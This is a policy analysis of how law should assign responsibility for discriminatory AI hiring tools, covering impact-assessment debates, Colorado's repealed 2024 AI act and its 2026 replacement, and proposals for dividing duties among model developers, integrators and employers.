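Scholars disagree about what happens when a company translates a legal duty into business terms. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan argued that companies take privacy more seriously when they treat it as one of their business risks. Edelman thought this translation usually defeats the purpose of the law, because companies put business goals first whenever the two conflict. Selbst finds Edelman's account convincing enough to expect little from many individual firms.

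Selbst proposes judging the two aims of an assessment separately. Assessments will get builders to think about harm early only at companies that want this, but the records can still be useful when many companies comply badly.

Selbst also hopes that careful companies will influence others, since firms in an industry tend to copy one another and hire people with similar training. A study of trucking companies found that those with large fleets and well-known names were more likely to do more for the environment than the law required. By analogy, a famous model developer has more reason to take care than a small, little-known integrator. But companies can also copy evasion, and Selbst reads both Edelman and Waldman as expecting that. Selbst admits that it is hard to tell how often companies do more than the law requires.

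The argument about learning is weaker if mainly the conscientious companies write candid reports, because regulators will then learn the most about the systems that worry them least. Selbst accepts that assessments may not work on a firm whose business depends on a harmful product, and gives the facial recognition company Clearview AI as an example. Selbst calls the duties second best in the long term, and concedes that they might be a mistake if lawmakers will act only once.

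### What Selbst would change

Companies can only weaken a law if it leaves them room to interpret it. Selbst therefore wants the law to set clear minimum outcomes, including some that cost companies money, and to give companies flexibility beyond those. The National Environmental Policy Act shows why clarity matters. Congress stated the act's ambitious goals in general terms, and in 1980 the Supreme Court held that it was essentially procedural. Courts could check whether an agency had considered the environmental damage, but could not reject a project because the damage was too great.

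For the hiring assistant, a minimum standard for outcomes might cap the gap between groups on a specified test. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act sets no such limit. Selbst acknowledges that the more a law relies on minimum standards, the more companies will aim only to meet them and treat the regulator as an opponent.

Selbst also thinks the law should specify which types of harm an assessment must cover, so that the company cannot leave out inconvenient ones. Metcalf and colleagues doubt that a regulator can write an adequate list alone, because regulators lack the necessary research and contact with the people affected. They want regulators, companies, affected communities and independent investigators to agree on the list. The two positions are compatible if the legal list is a minimum that others can add to.

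A fine for failing to file an assessment does not guarantee that the assessment is any good. Selbst discusses two alternatives. One is escalating penalties for companies that refuse to cooperate. The other is a graded duty, as in US environmental law, where a project that follows accepted solutions needs only a much shorter assessment. The cost of a full assessment then pushes companies towards those solutions.

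Under a graded duty, an integrator might qualify for the short version by deleting names and passing an approved test. But Gao and colleagues found that the effect of names can change from one model to the next, so the integrator would probably have to qualify again whenever the model changes.

Selbst would also build on documents that engineers already produce, such as model cards, which briefly describe a model's intended uses and how well it performs for different groups. Developers could write these with little extra effort, and integrators could use them in their own assessments. But a model card covers only what its developers chose to measure, so the criticism about who defines the impacts still applies.

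### How supporters answer the critics

If companies had to publish their assessments, outsiders could see which harms the companies had left out. Watkins and colleagues consider public access essential to accountability. Selbst worries that companies would write vaguer reports if competitors and critics could read them, and suggests that regulators could instead read the reports in private and publish the general lessons. But Selbst notes that secrecy makes it easier for an industry to capture its regulator.

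There is some evidence that publicity changes products. Metcalf and colleagues describe the Gender Shades project, in which Joy Buolamwini showed that facial recognition systems from major companies were least accurate for women with darker skin. A year later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that the systems in the original study were significantly less biased than others it had not covered. But Gender Shades was written by outside researchers who named products and reported their error rates, so it does not show whether a company would publish equally damaging results about itself.

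Outside review is the usual answer to the complaint that companies judge themselves. Metcalf and colleagues write that independent critics often cannot see a system's design because companies protect it as intellectual property. Reviewers paid by the company can see more but may be less independent, and Selbst reports that some auditing firms already offer "collaborative" audits. A law could give reviewers access and have someone other than the company choose and pay them. Illinois's audits of frontier developers do not start until 2028, so it is too early to tell from them whether outside review makes assessments more honest.

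Participation by affected people is meant to uncover harms the company would not think of. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman and colleagues, 2018) proposed a framework for public agencies that would help communities decide where, if anywhere, a system's use is acceptable. Watkins and colleagues warn that taking part does not give people any power over the result. A company can hold consultations to look as if it cares, and organised interests can manipulate a comment procedure.

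In 2021 Selbst found no assessment proposal with a workable plan for involving communities. Community groups often lack the money and technical knowledge to take part, and it is unclear who should represent a community. Job applicants are especially hard to involve because they are scattered and rarely know which software rejected them. Participation is therefore mostly untested as a safeguard for hiring tools.

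A power to block deployment would most directly answer the complaint that nobody can force a company to act. Metcalf and colleagues point out that US agencies can demand changes to private projects that would do too much environmental damage. The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment requires no approval before a system is used, so it will not show whether such a power works.

The power to block a product would also require a standard and a capable regulator. Selbst cites a review of social impact assessments that found companies tend to do just enough to satisfy regulators with few resources. An understaffed agency that could block the hiring assistant might still approve it after reading a well-written file. If the agency did block it, the integrator would have a strong reason to switch models or demand a fix from the developer. But the veto would not directly change the model that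 other products use.

### The facts in dispute

Both sides accept that companies know the most about their systems and have reasons not to examine them too closely. They disagree largely on factual questions, and in 2021 Watkins and colleagues noted a lack of evidence on whether algorithmic impact assessments would be effective.

One question is how many companies do the assessment properly when they expect little oversight. Selbst's argument requires only that some do, but it fails if almost none do. Another is whether companies change the product in response to what they find. Supporters expect them to, at least when the fix is cheap, whereas critics expect them to reword the assessment instead.

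Supporters also predict that job applicants will use assessments in court to show that an employer knew about a less discriminatory tool, whereas critics expect employers to use them to show that they took care, and judges to accept that claim without checking the tests.

Finally, it matters whether regulators collect the records, read them and write better rules as a result. Selbst tolerates poor compliance by individual companies mainly because regulators can learn from the records, which they can't do if the records stay in the companies' files.

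## The case for disclosure and liability instead, and Colorado's change of law

Critics who find process duties too weak usually want to strengthen them. Other critics would drop the duties, require companies to tell people when AI affects a decision about them, and rely on discrimination lawsuits to give companies a reason to be careful. Colorado largely adopted this second approach in May 2026, when it repealed a law built on process duties before any company had to comply with it.

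### What the 2024 act would have required

Colorado's first act, SB 24-205, was meant to stop AI systems from discriminating unlawfully in "consequential decisions", such as those about jobs, loans, housing and health care. According to Plural's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a legislative summary, developers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination. A developer that met the act's specific requirements, such as giving deployers documentation, was presumed to have used reasonable care, though the state could rebut that presumption.

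The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined a developer as anyone doing business in the state who develops an AI system or intentionally and substantially modifies one. In the hiring example, the definition would probably have covered both the integrator and the company that trained the language model. xAI, which makes the general-purpose model Grok, thought the act applied to it. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) lists résumé screening as one use of Grok and argues that Grok counts as high-risk because people rely on it for consequential decisions.

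Employers and other deployers also had to take reasonable care. The trade publication HR Dive reported that they had to have a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of any modification. They also had to notify the people affected and publish a statement about the systems they used. According to IAPP's *The Colorado AI Act*, deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the programme and the assessment if they did not train the system on their own data, kept to the uses already disclosed, and gave consumers the developer's impact assessment.

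An employer with 200 staff would therefore have had to assess its hiring assistant every year, which the EU's AI Act does not require of private employers. It would probably also have had to repeat the assessment whenever the integrator switched to a new language model. This would have been useful because the name effect varies between models.

According to xAI, the 2024 act also required a developer to inform the attorney general if its system had discriminated or was reasonably likely to, or if the developer received a credible report of discrimination. An employer that found a name effect could have sent its evidence to the integrator or the model's developer, which would then have had to tell the attorney general. The penalty for a violation was $20,000.

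### How Colorado came to replace it

Governor Jared Polis expressed reservations when he signed the act in May 2024, and within weeks he announced plans with Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, to revise it. The revision took two years. Duball (2026) reports in *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* that lawmakers failed to agree on amendments in 2025, even in a special session, and only delayed the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

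xAI sued in April 2026. It argued that the act would force it to change what Grok says to suit the state's views, in breach of the First Amendment, and that the act reached conduct outside Colorado. It also called the act too vague, because it failed to define terms such as "algorithmic discrimination" adequately. Another complaint was that the act exempted differential treatment intended to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

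The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the department argued that a company that must monitor for disparities, and faces liability for them, will adjust its system by demographic group until the disparities disappear. In the hiring example, this objection applies more strongly to adjusting applicants' scores by race than to deleting their names, because deleting names treats everyone alike. The court had not ruled on any of these claims by mid-November 2026.

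Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, but the attorney general may not be able to enforce it at first, because in April the court approved a pause that also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session. Under that pause, the attorney general cannot pursue violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, or in the 14 days after that ruling.

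xAI had not filed the request by mid-November. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), calculated that it was due by 11 June. But the order can also be read as giving xAI 28 days from the adoption of final rules under the new act, and those rules were still in draft in late October. On that reading, companies could break the new act in January 2027 without consequences from the attorney general, who alone can enforce its disclosure duties.

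### What the new act requires

The new act covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people, so the hiring assistant almost certainly qualifies. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the integrator is a "developer" because it sells such technology. It must give the employer:

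- a general statement of the intended uses and of known harmful or inappropriate uses;
- the categories of training data, as far as it knows them;
- known limitations and risks, including circumstances in which nobody should use the tool;
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review;
- the information the employer needs for its own notices to applicants.

The integrator must also tell the employer about material updates within a reasonable time. These include a new version or changed model parameters, if the integrator knows or should know that the change is likely to affect results. Replacing the language model would probably count.

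The word "known" limits the value of these documents. The new act does not require anyone to test the tool, unlike New York City's hiring law, which requires a bias audit. If an integrator tests whether changing a name changes the ranking and finds that it does, it must tell every customer, while a competitor that never ran the test has nothing to disclose. The duty could therefore discourage the tests that would make the documents useful.

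Before the decision, the employer must tell applicants that it uses such technology, though a prominent public notice is enough. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the tool played. It must also tell the applicant how to ask for more information, including the tool's name, version and developer, and the sources of the personal data.

A rejected applicant can correct false personal data and ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training, the authority to overturn the decision and enough information to understand the main factors behind the ranking. The reviewer must also consider the underlying evidence and may not default to the tool's output.

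Such a review could help an applicant whose work history the tool misread. It is much less likely to reveal the name effect, because the reviewer sees one application and cannot tell how the model would have ranked it under another name. A reviewer who reversed an unfair rejection would not have to report the problem to the integrator, because the required information goes from the integrator to the employer. The new act also has no equivalent of the old duty to report discrimination to the attorney general.

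### General-purpose models under the new act

The Colorado General Assembly excluded systems that communicate with consumers in natural language, such as chatbots. The exclusion applies only if nobody has contracted, advertised, configured or intended the system for use in consequential decisions, and its acceptable use policy forbids that use. The hiring assistant cannot qualify because the integrator designed it to rank applicants.

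The exclusion is harder to apply when an employer pastes applications into a general chatbot whose terms forbid this. The first condition refers to what "a person" intended, without specifying whose intention counts. If the employer's intention counts, the exclusion does not apply, and the employer owes applicants notices and human review. If only the supplier's counts, the employer owes them neither, even though it broke the chatbot's terms. The text allows the second reading, although it would reward careless employers, which lawmakers probably did not want. Discrimination law applies to the employer either way.

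On both readings, the chatbot company has disclosure duties only if it marketed, configured or contracted the system for such decisions, and it is not liable under the act for uses it did not intend. The employer does not take on a developer's duties either, because the act exempts companies that adapt a system only for internal use. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, would give the same employer a provider's duties.

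A second exclusion covers component makers. They count as developers only if they designed, marketed or contracted the component for use in covered technology. Even then, they are exempt if someone built the component into such technology without their "actual knowledge".

A developer that sells a general-purpose language model therefore probably has no duties when an integrator signs up online and builds a hiring assistant with it. The developer probably does have duties if it knows about the product and has either advertised the model for screening applicants or signed a contract that mentions hiring. The knowledge test gives the developer a reason not to ask customers what they are building, although it would need to know this to test the model for their uses. The test also means that an integrator may have no right to the developer's help, a right that the written agreement under Article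 25 would provide in the EU.

The August 2026 draft rules may change part of this. According to Byte Back (2026), they extend obligations to "midstream developers", a term that seems to fit integrators better than companies that train models.

| Company | 2024 act, never applied | 2026 act, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the language model | Probably reasonable care, documentation and reports of discrimination | Usually nothing, unless it offers the model for such decisions and knows of the use |
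| Integrator | Reasonable care, documentation and reports of discrimination | Documentation, notice of updates, records for three years |
| Employer | Reasonable care, risk management programme, yearly impact assessment, notices | Notices, correction of data, human review, records for three years |

### Who pays for discrimination

In lawsuits under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, section 1707 requires courts to divide fault among developers and deployers according to how much each was to blame. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. If the integrator sold the hiring assistant for ranking warehouse staff and the employer used it to decide whom to promote, the employer alone would probably be liable.

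The section also voids contract terms that make one party cover liability for the other's discriminatory acts or omissions. Without this rule, an integrator could sell a biased tool and require each employer to pay for any resulting claims. An employer with little bargaining power might accept, and the integrator would then have less reason to test. Companies can still buy insurance, although an insurer might charge more if they do not test.

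The ban may not apply to the company that trained the model. It covers contracts between developers and deployers, and contracts for using the technology in consequential decisions. A general agreement to supply a language model to an integrator is arguably neither. In that case, the model's developer could still require the integrator to cover its losses, and the company best able to retrain the model would face the least financial pressure to do so.

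### Would liability lead companies to test?

Supporters of Colorado's change expect companies to assess their tools without being required to. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) argues that once companies can no longer shift liability by contract, developers and deployers may test their systems and set up internal controls to show that they took reasonable care. The law firm also expects companies to need such controls to explain decisions to consumers. On this view, companies still have a reason to assess their tools after Colorado removed the required paperwork, and each can choose the tests that suit its product.

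The approach has advantages over a process duty. A company that expects to pay damages for discrimination gains nothing from a well-written file about a biased tool. It also has a reason to act on what it finds, which is the fourth of the five conditions. Under the new act, compliance is no defence to other claims, which makes it harder for an employer to use its notices in court the way Edelman and colleagues found employers using their policies.

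But the pressure depends on how likely the company is to pay. Suppose an integrator would spend $50,000 to test for a name effect and fix it, and would lose $1 million in a successful lawsuit. The work pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of losing such a lawsuit by more than five percentage points. For an applicant to win, someone must notice the harm, trace it to the tool and prove it. If each step succeeds one time in three, the applicant's chance of winning is one in 27, or just under 4%, and the integrator saves money by doing nothing. These numbers are invented, and a class action with thousands of applicants could make testing worthwhile even if the chance of losing were much lower.

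The notices help with the first step, because rejected applicants will learn that a tool influenced the decision, but they won't learn how it treated anyone else. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* describes draft rules that would require the principal reasons for a rejection and rule out generic statements about "internal policies". But an employer could truthfully write that an applicant had less relevant experience without either of them knowing that the model had judged that experience partly by the applicant's name.

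Detecting a small bias takes a large sample. If a tool put forward 20% of applicants from one group and 18% from another, a standard statistical test would need about 6,000 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few employers have that many applicants for similar jobs, and no single applicant has the data. The integrator could pool results from all its customers, but the new act does not require it to check for bias.

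Tracing should become easier, since applicants can ask for the tool's name and version, and companies must keep records for three years. But the hiring assistant's version number might not reveal which language model it used. Dividing the fault is also difficult when the integrator wrote the instructions, another company trained the model and the employer chose how far to trust the ranking. The class-action claims against Workday suggest that applicants can sometimes pursue claims against the software company, but the plaintiffs still have to prove their case.

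Proof may even be harder than under the repealed act. An annual impact assessment might have recorded a less discriminatory tool that the employer passed over. The records the new act mentions are more basic, such as version identifiers and lists of changes. Colorado now relies more on lawsuits but no longer requires a document that plaintiffs could have used.

Discrimination law applied to employers long before either act, so the legal risk is not new. Colorado adds the notices, the ban on shifting liability and a clearer basis for suing software firms. Goodwin's argument is a prediction about how companies will respond to these additions, and Colorado can't provide evidence for or against it until the act has been in force for some time. Liability also takes effect slowly. By the time a court rules on a biased tool, the integrator may have replaced the model several times, and thousands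 of applicants may have looked for work elsewhere.

### Objections to the new act

Consumer advocates object mainly to what the legislature removed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) calls the lost provisions important safety and testing requirements. They include the duty of care, risk management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. The group also objects that individuals cannot sue over violations of the new act. An applicant who receives no notice can only complain about this to the attorney general, but may still sue for discrimination.

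EPIC also criticises the exemptions for many industries, while Goodwin emphasises that the new act removed exemptions for banks and narrowed those for health care. Both descriptions have some basis in the act. Insurers that comply with separate state rules on algorithms have to do little more in their insurance business, and most decisions by health-care organisations are exempt. But neither exemption covers employment, so a hospital or insurer that uses the hiring assistant has the same duties as any other employer.

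Rodriguez, who sponsored both acts, told Colorado Public Radio that the second was "not as comprehensive" and that he was "not happy with that". In October 2026 EPIC and two other groups told the state that many of its draft rules would still let deployers avoid responsibility for harm.

Enforcement also looks weak. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. For the 2026–27 fiscal year, the legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the new act, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. That staff is unlikely to inspect many hiring tools, so meeting the fifth condition, that somebody checks, will depend mostly on complaints and lawsuits.

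### Industry's arguments about cost and vagueness

Businesses called the 2024 act complex and burdensome, and Polis agreed that it created a "complex compliance regime". An employer using five AI tools would have needed up to five assessments a year, each about a product it did not build. The cost argument is plausible for small firms, although the act's exception for deployers with fewer than 50 employees would have helped many of them. The president of the Colorado Technology Association, who served on the governor's working group, told Duball that the new act was more workable for startups, small businesses and employers.

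Replacing assessments with disclosure has not settled the complaints. In October 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce objected that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The Chamber asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of the duties. The attorney general's office had said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw pointed out that this statement was not binding and did not define the term.

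The dispute about vagueness is now over the phrase "materially influence". Under the October draft, the state presumes material influence if the tool's output was about the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it and the final decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw objects that a recruiter who studies an application independently and agrees with the ranking would trigger the presumption. The objection is fair as a point about causation, but only the employer knows how its recruiter reached the decision, and the employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review. Without a presumption, an employer could avoid the act by having someone glance at each ranking and approve it.

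Crenshaw's objection to the rules on data sources is stronger. The draft would require a deployer to name each source of personal data, and would presume that the deployer knows the sources its vendors use. An employer often cannot see what information its hiring software draws on, and may have no contract with the companies that supplied it. The Chamber would limit the employer's duty to naming the source that gave it the information directly. That would cost employers less, but if a data broker's file contained a mistake, a rejected applicant might learn only the name of the software firm and never find the broker.

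## Three views on who should carry the duties

Colorado's draft rules would make an employer name data sources that only its suppliers can see. Any law on general-purpose AI can run into this problem, because the company that has a duty may lack the information or control to carry it out. Some researchers would regulate each use of AI, others would put the main duties on model developers, and others would divide the duties according to what each company controls, knows and can do.

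### Regulating uses

Wang and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model is a poor target for regulation because its uses have little in common. Older tools for hiring, lending and screening tenants all supported decisions about people, so they raised similar concerns about fairness and transparency, and one law could cover them. A language model's other uses raise different concerns, such as unsuitable content in children's stories, leaks of client information from legal documents and security flaws in code.

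A rule for the model as a whole would have to ignore these differences. The features that stay the same across uses are mostly technical, such as the model's size or the amount of computation used to train it. Regulators can define and measure these easily, but can learn little from them about whether the model ranks job applicants fairly. Wang and colleagues therefore expect such rules to cover every use without dealing properly with any of them.

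Technical thresholds can also cover the wrong systems. A threshold based on training computation might include a harmless climate model and miss a misinformation bot that took little computation to train. Companies can also design their products to avoid such thresholds. EU rules on genetically modified crops covered plants altered with recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. According to Wang and colleagues, the resulting crops may be at least as risky as the regulated ones.

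They would still allow rules based on technical properties when three conditions hold:

- rules about uses and consequences are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question;
- the risk is severe and plausible, and it comes from the technology itself or the way someone has configured it;
- the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

A model that helps someone build a biological weapon could meet these conditions, since a law that applied only after the harm would come too late. The name effect probably does not meet the first condition, because discrimination law already applies to hiring decisions whatever technology the employer uses.

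Wang and colleagues also want regulators to examine the whole "risk chain" of a use, the sequence of actions that leads to harm. For a biological weapon, the chain starts with a malicious intention and an idea. Someone must then turn the idea into genetic data, turn the data into a live pathogen, and grow, test and release it. Obstacles such as missing knowledge, high costs and restricted materials make each step harder.

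Regulators would identify these obstacles and work out which ones existing laws rely on. They would then ask whether AI weakens those obstacles by combining several steps into one, finding a method that uses unrestricted materials, or making the work faster and cheaper. If access to materials remains the main obstacle, controls on suppliers might achieve more than another rule about the model.

Wang and colleagues apply this method only to biosecurity, but it can be adapted to hiring. The chain would run from the job advert through the application, the integrator's instructions and the model's ranking to the recruiter's decision. In the past, an applicant rejected by one biased recruiter might have done better with another. If hundreds of hiring products use the same model, the applicant may meet the same bias at every employer. A regulator who inspected one employer at a time could easily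 miss this.

In the hiring example, regulating uses would put most of the duties on the employer, which makes the decisions, and the integrator, which designs the product for hiring. The developer could still be responsible for some harms, but it would not have to assess its model for use in hiring just because the model is large.

Requiring employers to check for the name effect seems inefficient. Gao and colleagues found it by testing the models directly, while such a rule would make thousands of employers look for the same fault, and few if any of them could retrain the model. Wang and colleagues would reply that tests of a model in isolation poorly predict the harm it does in a particular use.

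### Putting the main duties on developers

The case for putting the duties on developers is that there are few of them and they control the design. A regulator can supervise a handful of companies more closely than thousands of employers. A developer that removes a bias from its model can correct every product that uses the new version, including products whose buyers never noticed the problem.

Many specialists support a version of this view. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks within their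 expertise, so 34 to 163 people assessed each risk.

The experts rated seven types of actor on a scale from 1, "not at all responsible", to 5, "primarily responsible". The median rating for developers of general-purpose models was 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also received a 4 or 5 for most risks. The experts gave deployers moderate to high responsibility for many risks, and mostly gave people affected by AI systems a 2 or 3.

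The same experts considered affected people among the most vulnerable to the risks. Saeri and colleagues see an incentive problem in this, because a developer that slows down to make its model safer loses business, while the benefits go largely to other people. They therefore think voluntary action by developers will not be enough.

They also argue that deployers would act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the most severe harms. This argument is convincing for cyberattacks and weapons, but it applies less well to hiring, where an employer that finds bias in a tool can stop using it before it rejects more applicants.

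Some experts disagreed with the majority. One argued that users should bear more responsibility for discrimination than developers, because nobody can make a general-purpose tool harmless and keep it useful. This expert compared developers to knife manufacturers, who would make only blunt knives if the law held them responsible for stabbings. Another said that many firms building specialised tools switch on a cloud provider's bias detection and trust it, which makes the provider highly responsible too.

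The study is good evidence of what specialists in AI risk believe, though its participants may worry more about AI than other experts do. Only nine participants said they worked for a frontier AI company, and 79% of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America. The study cannot show that a legal duty on developers would reduce harm, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures work or what they cost.

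The scale also combined three questions: whether an actor should act, whether it has the skills and resources to do so, and how much it contributes to the harm. A rating of 5 could therefore mean that developers can fix a problem or that they are morally obliged to. Saeri and colleagues consider disagreement about responsibility largely normative, so better data would not resolve all of it.

The ratings also don't show how to divide the work, because an expert could give both developers and deployers a 5 for the same risk. The categories fit the hiring example poorly too, since the integrator could count as a developer of specialised AI or, like the employer, as a deployer. The results therefore offer little guidance on how to split duties between the integrator and the employer.

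Under this view, the model's developer would test for name bias across many jobs before each release and correct any it found. The integrator and the employer would mainly follow instructions and report problems. This arrangement would work better for the name effect than for a bias that appears only in particular jobs.

A correction also reaches only the copies that users update or the developer controls. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, note that a developer in effect cannot shut down systems that others build from published model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. An integrator that has downloaded a biased model could keep using it after the developer releases a better one.

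### Dividing duties by control, knowledge and capability

Barrett and colleagues' profile is voluntary guidance from the University of California, Berkeley, written mainly for developers. Under this guidance, a company should take on a risk management task if it has enough information and capability to do something useful about the risk, or substantially more than the other companies involved.

In the hiring example, the developer would run the tests that need direct access to the model or its training data. It would also identify foreseeable uses and misuses, and give integrators the information they need. The integrator and the employer would assess the product in its actual setting, ask the developer for any missing information, and report serious biases that might affect other companies' products. A company that trained the model further would take on some of the developer's tasks, since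 its changes can give the model new capabilities.

Brown (2023) also argues for such reporting in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*. Small firms that sell directly to customers may lack the power or access to deal with every risk, so they need a way to report problems to the supplier best placed to fix them. The profile's reporting duty would fill the gap that the EU's AI Act leaves between the integrator and the developer.

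The profile also counts capability that a company has the "opportunity to develop". This closes a loophole, because a rule based only on what companies know gives them a reason not to find out. In *Deployers and developers*, Razis describes AB 2930, a California bill that did not pass. It would have banned algorithmic discrimination only if a deployer had identified a risk and left it unaddressed, so some employers could have escaped the ban by never doing an assessment.

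Teichmann proposes four principles for dividing duties: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. All except benefit are close to the profile's rule. A developer controls training and has the expertise to test the model, while an employer controls how recruiters use the ranking and should foresee that a hiring tool might discriminate.

Under the benefit principle, companies that profit from AI should also help pay to make it safe. If an AI hiring assistant saves an employer money, the employer should spend some of the savings on monitoring and staff training. Teichmann also warns that if only providers had duties, deployers might use AI recklessly because they could say the provider had certified the system.

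The four principles can conflict, however, and Teichmann does not rank them. For example, an employer benefits from the hiring assistant but cannot retrain the model, so the employer might pay for a test through the price of the product while the developer carries it out. Teichmann also accepts lighter duties for developers that publish their models, because they have given up control over later uses. But they chose to do so, and Barrett and colleagues instead advise them to release the model in stages first, while they can still respond to problems.

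BSA, a software industry group, also favours dividing the duties. Its *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* argues that responsibilities should fit each company's role and the information it has. A developer can describe how it designed and trained the model, and an integrator can describe the changes it made. BSA considers the deployer generally best placed to review the outputs, include human oversight and receive complaints. It compares this division to privacy law, which distinguishes the company that decides how to use personal data from the company that processes the data on its behalf.

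BSA represents software companies, which in the hiring example would usually be developers or integrators. These companies would gain from a rule that mainly requires them to describe their products and leaves ongoing monitoring to their customers. BSA argues for limiting developers' duties partly because developers don't know how customers use their models. But a developer could often learn more by asking its customers, and the profile's rule might require it to. BSA's proposal also does not say what a developer must do when a customer reports a fault.

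In 2024, Razis, then a policy manager at the hiring software company Workday, made a similar case, defending Colorado's original act because it put duties on both developers and deployers. Razis objected to letting some employers rely on a developer's impact assessment, because test results from pooled data can differ from results for one employer's applicants. US employers also cannot delegate their duty not to discriminate.

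The argument about testing is sound, and an assessment by the vendor alone could falsely reassure employers. But Workday has a commercial interest in having employers do more of the work. Small employers have too few applicants for a reliable test, so the work would cost them money and reveal little.

Applied to the hiring assistant, the different proposals would probably divide the main duties as follows:

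| Proposal | Developer | Integrator | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate uses | Duties for catastrophic risks, but few for hiring | Assess the hiring assistant | Assess its own use of the tool |
| Main duties on developers | Test for name bias before each release and correct it | Follow instructions and pass on complaints | Follow instructions and report problems |
| Divide by information and capability (Barrett and colleagues) | Test the model, inform integrators | Test the product, request information, report serious biases | Check results in its own hiring, report serious biases |
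| Divide by role (BSA) | Describe the model's design and training | Describe its changes to the model | Monitor use, review outputs, handle complaints |

Saeri and colleagues note that sharing responsibility among several companies can add layers of protection, but can also leave no one responsible. The profile reduces this risk by letting tasks overlap. If the developer and the integrator can both test for name bias, both should. This costs more, but one company may catch a bias that the other misses.

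The division of duties may also need to change as products do. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports that the same Berkeley centre published a separate profile for AI agents, which can make decisions and pursue goals independently. If the hiring assistant began contacting and rejecting applicants without a recruiter, the employer would have less control over each decision, and the outcome would depend more on the limits the integrator had set.

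### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

Economists often answer such questions with the least-cost-avoider principle, which places the duty on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. The idea is most closely associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. If a $10 guard on a machine prevents the same injury as $200 of training for its operator, the law should make the manufacturer fit the guard.

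Suppose a developer could correct the name effect in its model for $400,000. Alternatively, each integrator could delete names from applications for $5,000, or each employer could check and adjust its rankings for $2,000. If 200 integrators and 20,000 employers use the model, the total cost would be $1 million for the integrators or $40 million for the employers, so the developer should have the duty.

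If only 50 integrators use the model for hiring, they could all delete names for a total of $250,000, and the duty should fall on them. These figures are invented and assume that each measure works equally well, but they illustrate how the cheapest solution depends partly on how many products share a fault. The case for duties on developers is therefore stronger when a fault appears in many products. A fault confined to one use may be cheaper to fix in that product.

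The principle gives no single answer when prevention needs two companies. Suppose the model ranks nurses who trained abroad too low, but only for certain hospital jobs. The hospital can discover this by monitoring its hiring for $50,000, and the developer can correct the model for $100,000 once it knows what is wrong. If the bias would do $1 million of harm, it is clearly worth spending $150,000 to prevent it:

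| Who acts | Cost of prevention | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Hospital only | $50,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Developer only | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Both | $150,000 | $0 | $150,000 |

The hospital's part of the work is cheaper, but that does not make the hospital the least-cost avoider, because its monitoring prevents nothing unless the developer acts on the results. (The example assumes that the hospital has to keep using the tool. If it could easily switch to another product, it might avoid the harm alone.)

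In theory, the law could still make one company liable for all the harm and leave it to pay the other for help. A hospital facing a $1 million claim would pay the developer $100,000 for a correction. But the hospital may have no contract with the developer, and the developer might not consider one customer's request worth its time. If many hospitals have the same problem, each also has a reason to wait for another to pay, since all would benefit from the corrected model.

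Making the developer liable for everything would avoid some of these difficulties, because a single company could arrange monitoring through its integrators. But hospitals would then have less reason to look for problems themselves, which is close to the recklessness Teichmann warns about.

Wang and colleagues explain that product liability law can hold every company in the chain of sale liable to the injured person, and courts let the companies sort out who ultimately pays. But a component's supplier is generally liable only if the component is defective, if integration makes it defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into the product. Applying these rules to general-purpose models could make lawsuits longer and more expensive, because the companies' contributions are hard to separate.

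Lawmakers could instead give each company the duties that only it can carry out. The hospital would monitor its hiring and report what it found, the integrator would pass the report on, and the developer would have to investigate credible reports and correct serious faults. The developer's duty is essential because otherwise it could ignore the reports. Lawmakers would still have to consider how the duties interact, because a developer that expects its customers to find every fault may do less testing itself.

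## Whether required assessments are carried out and checked

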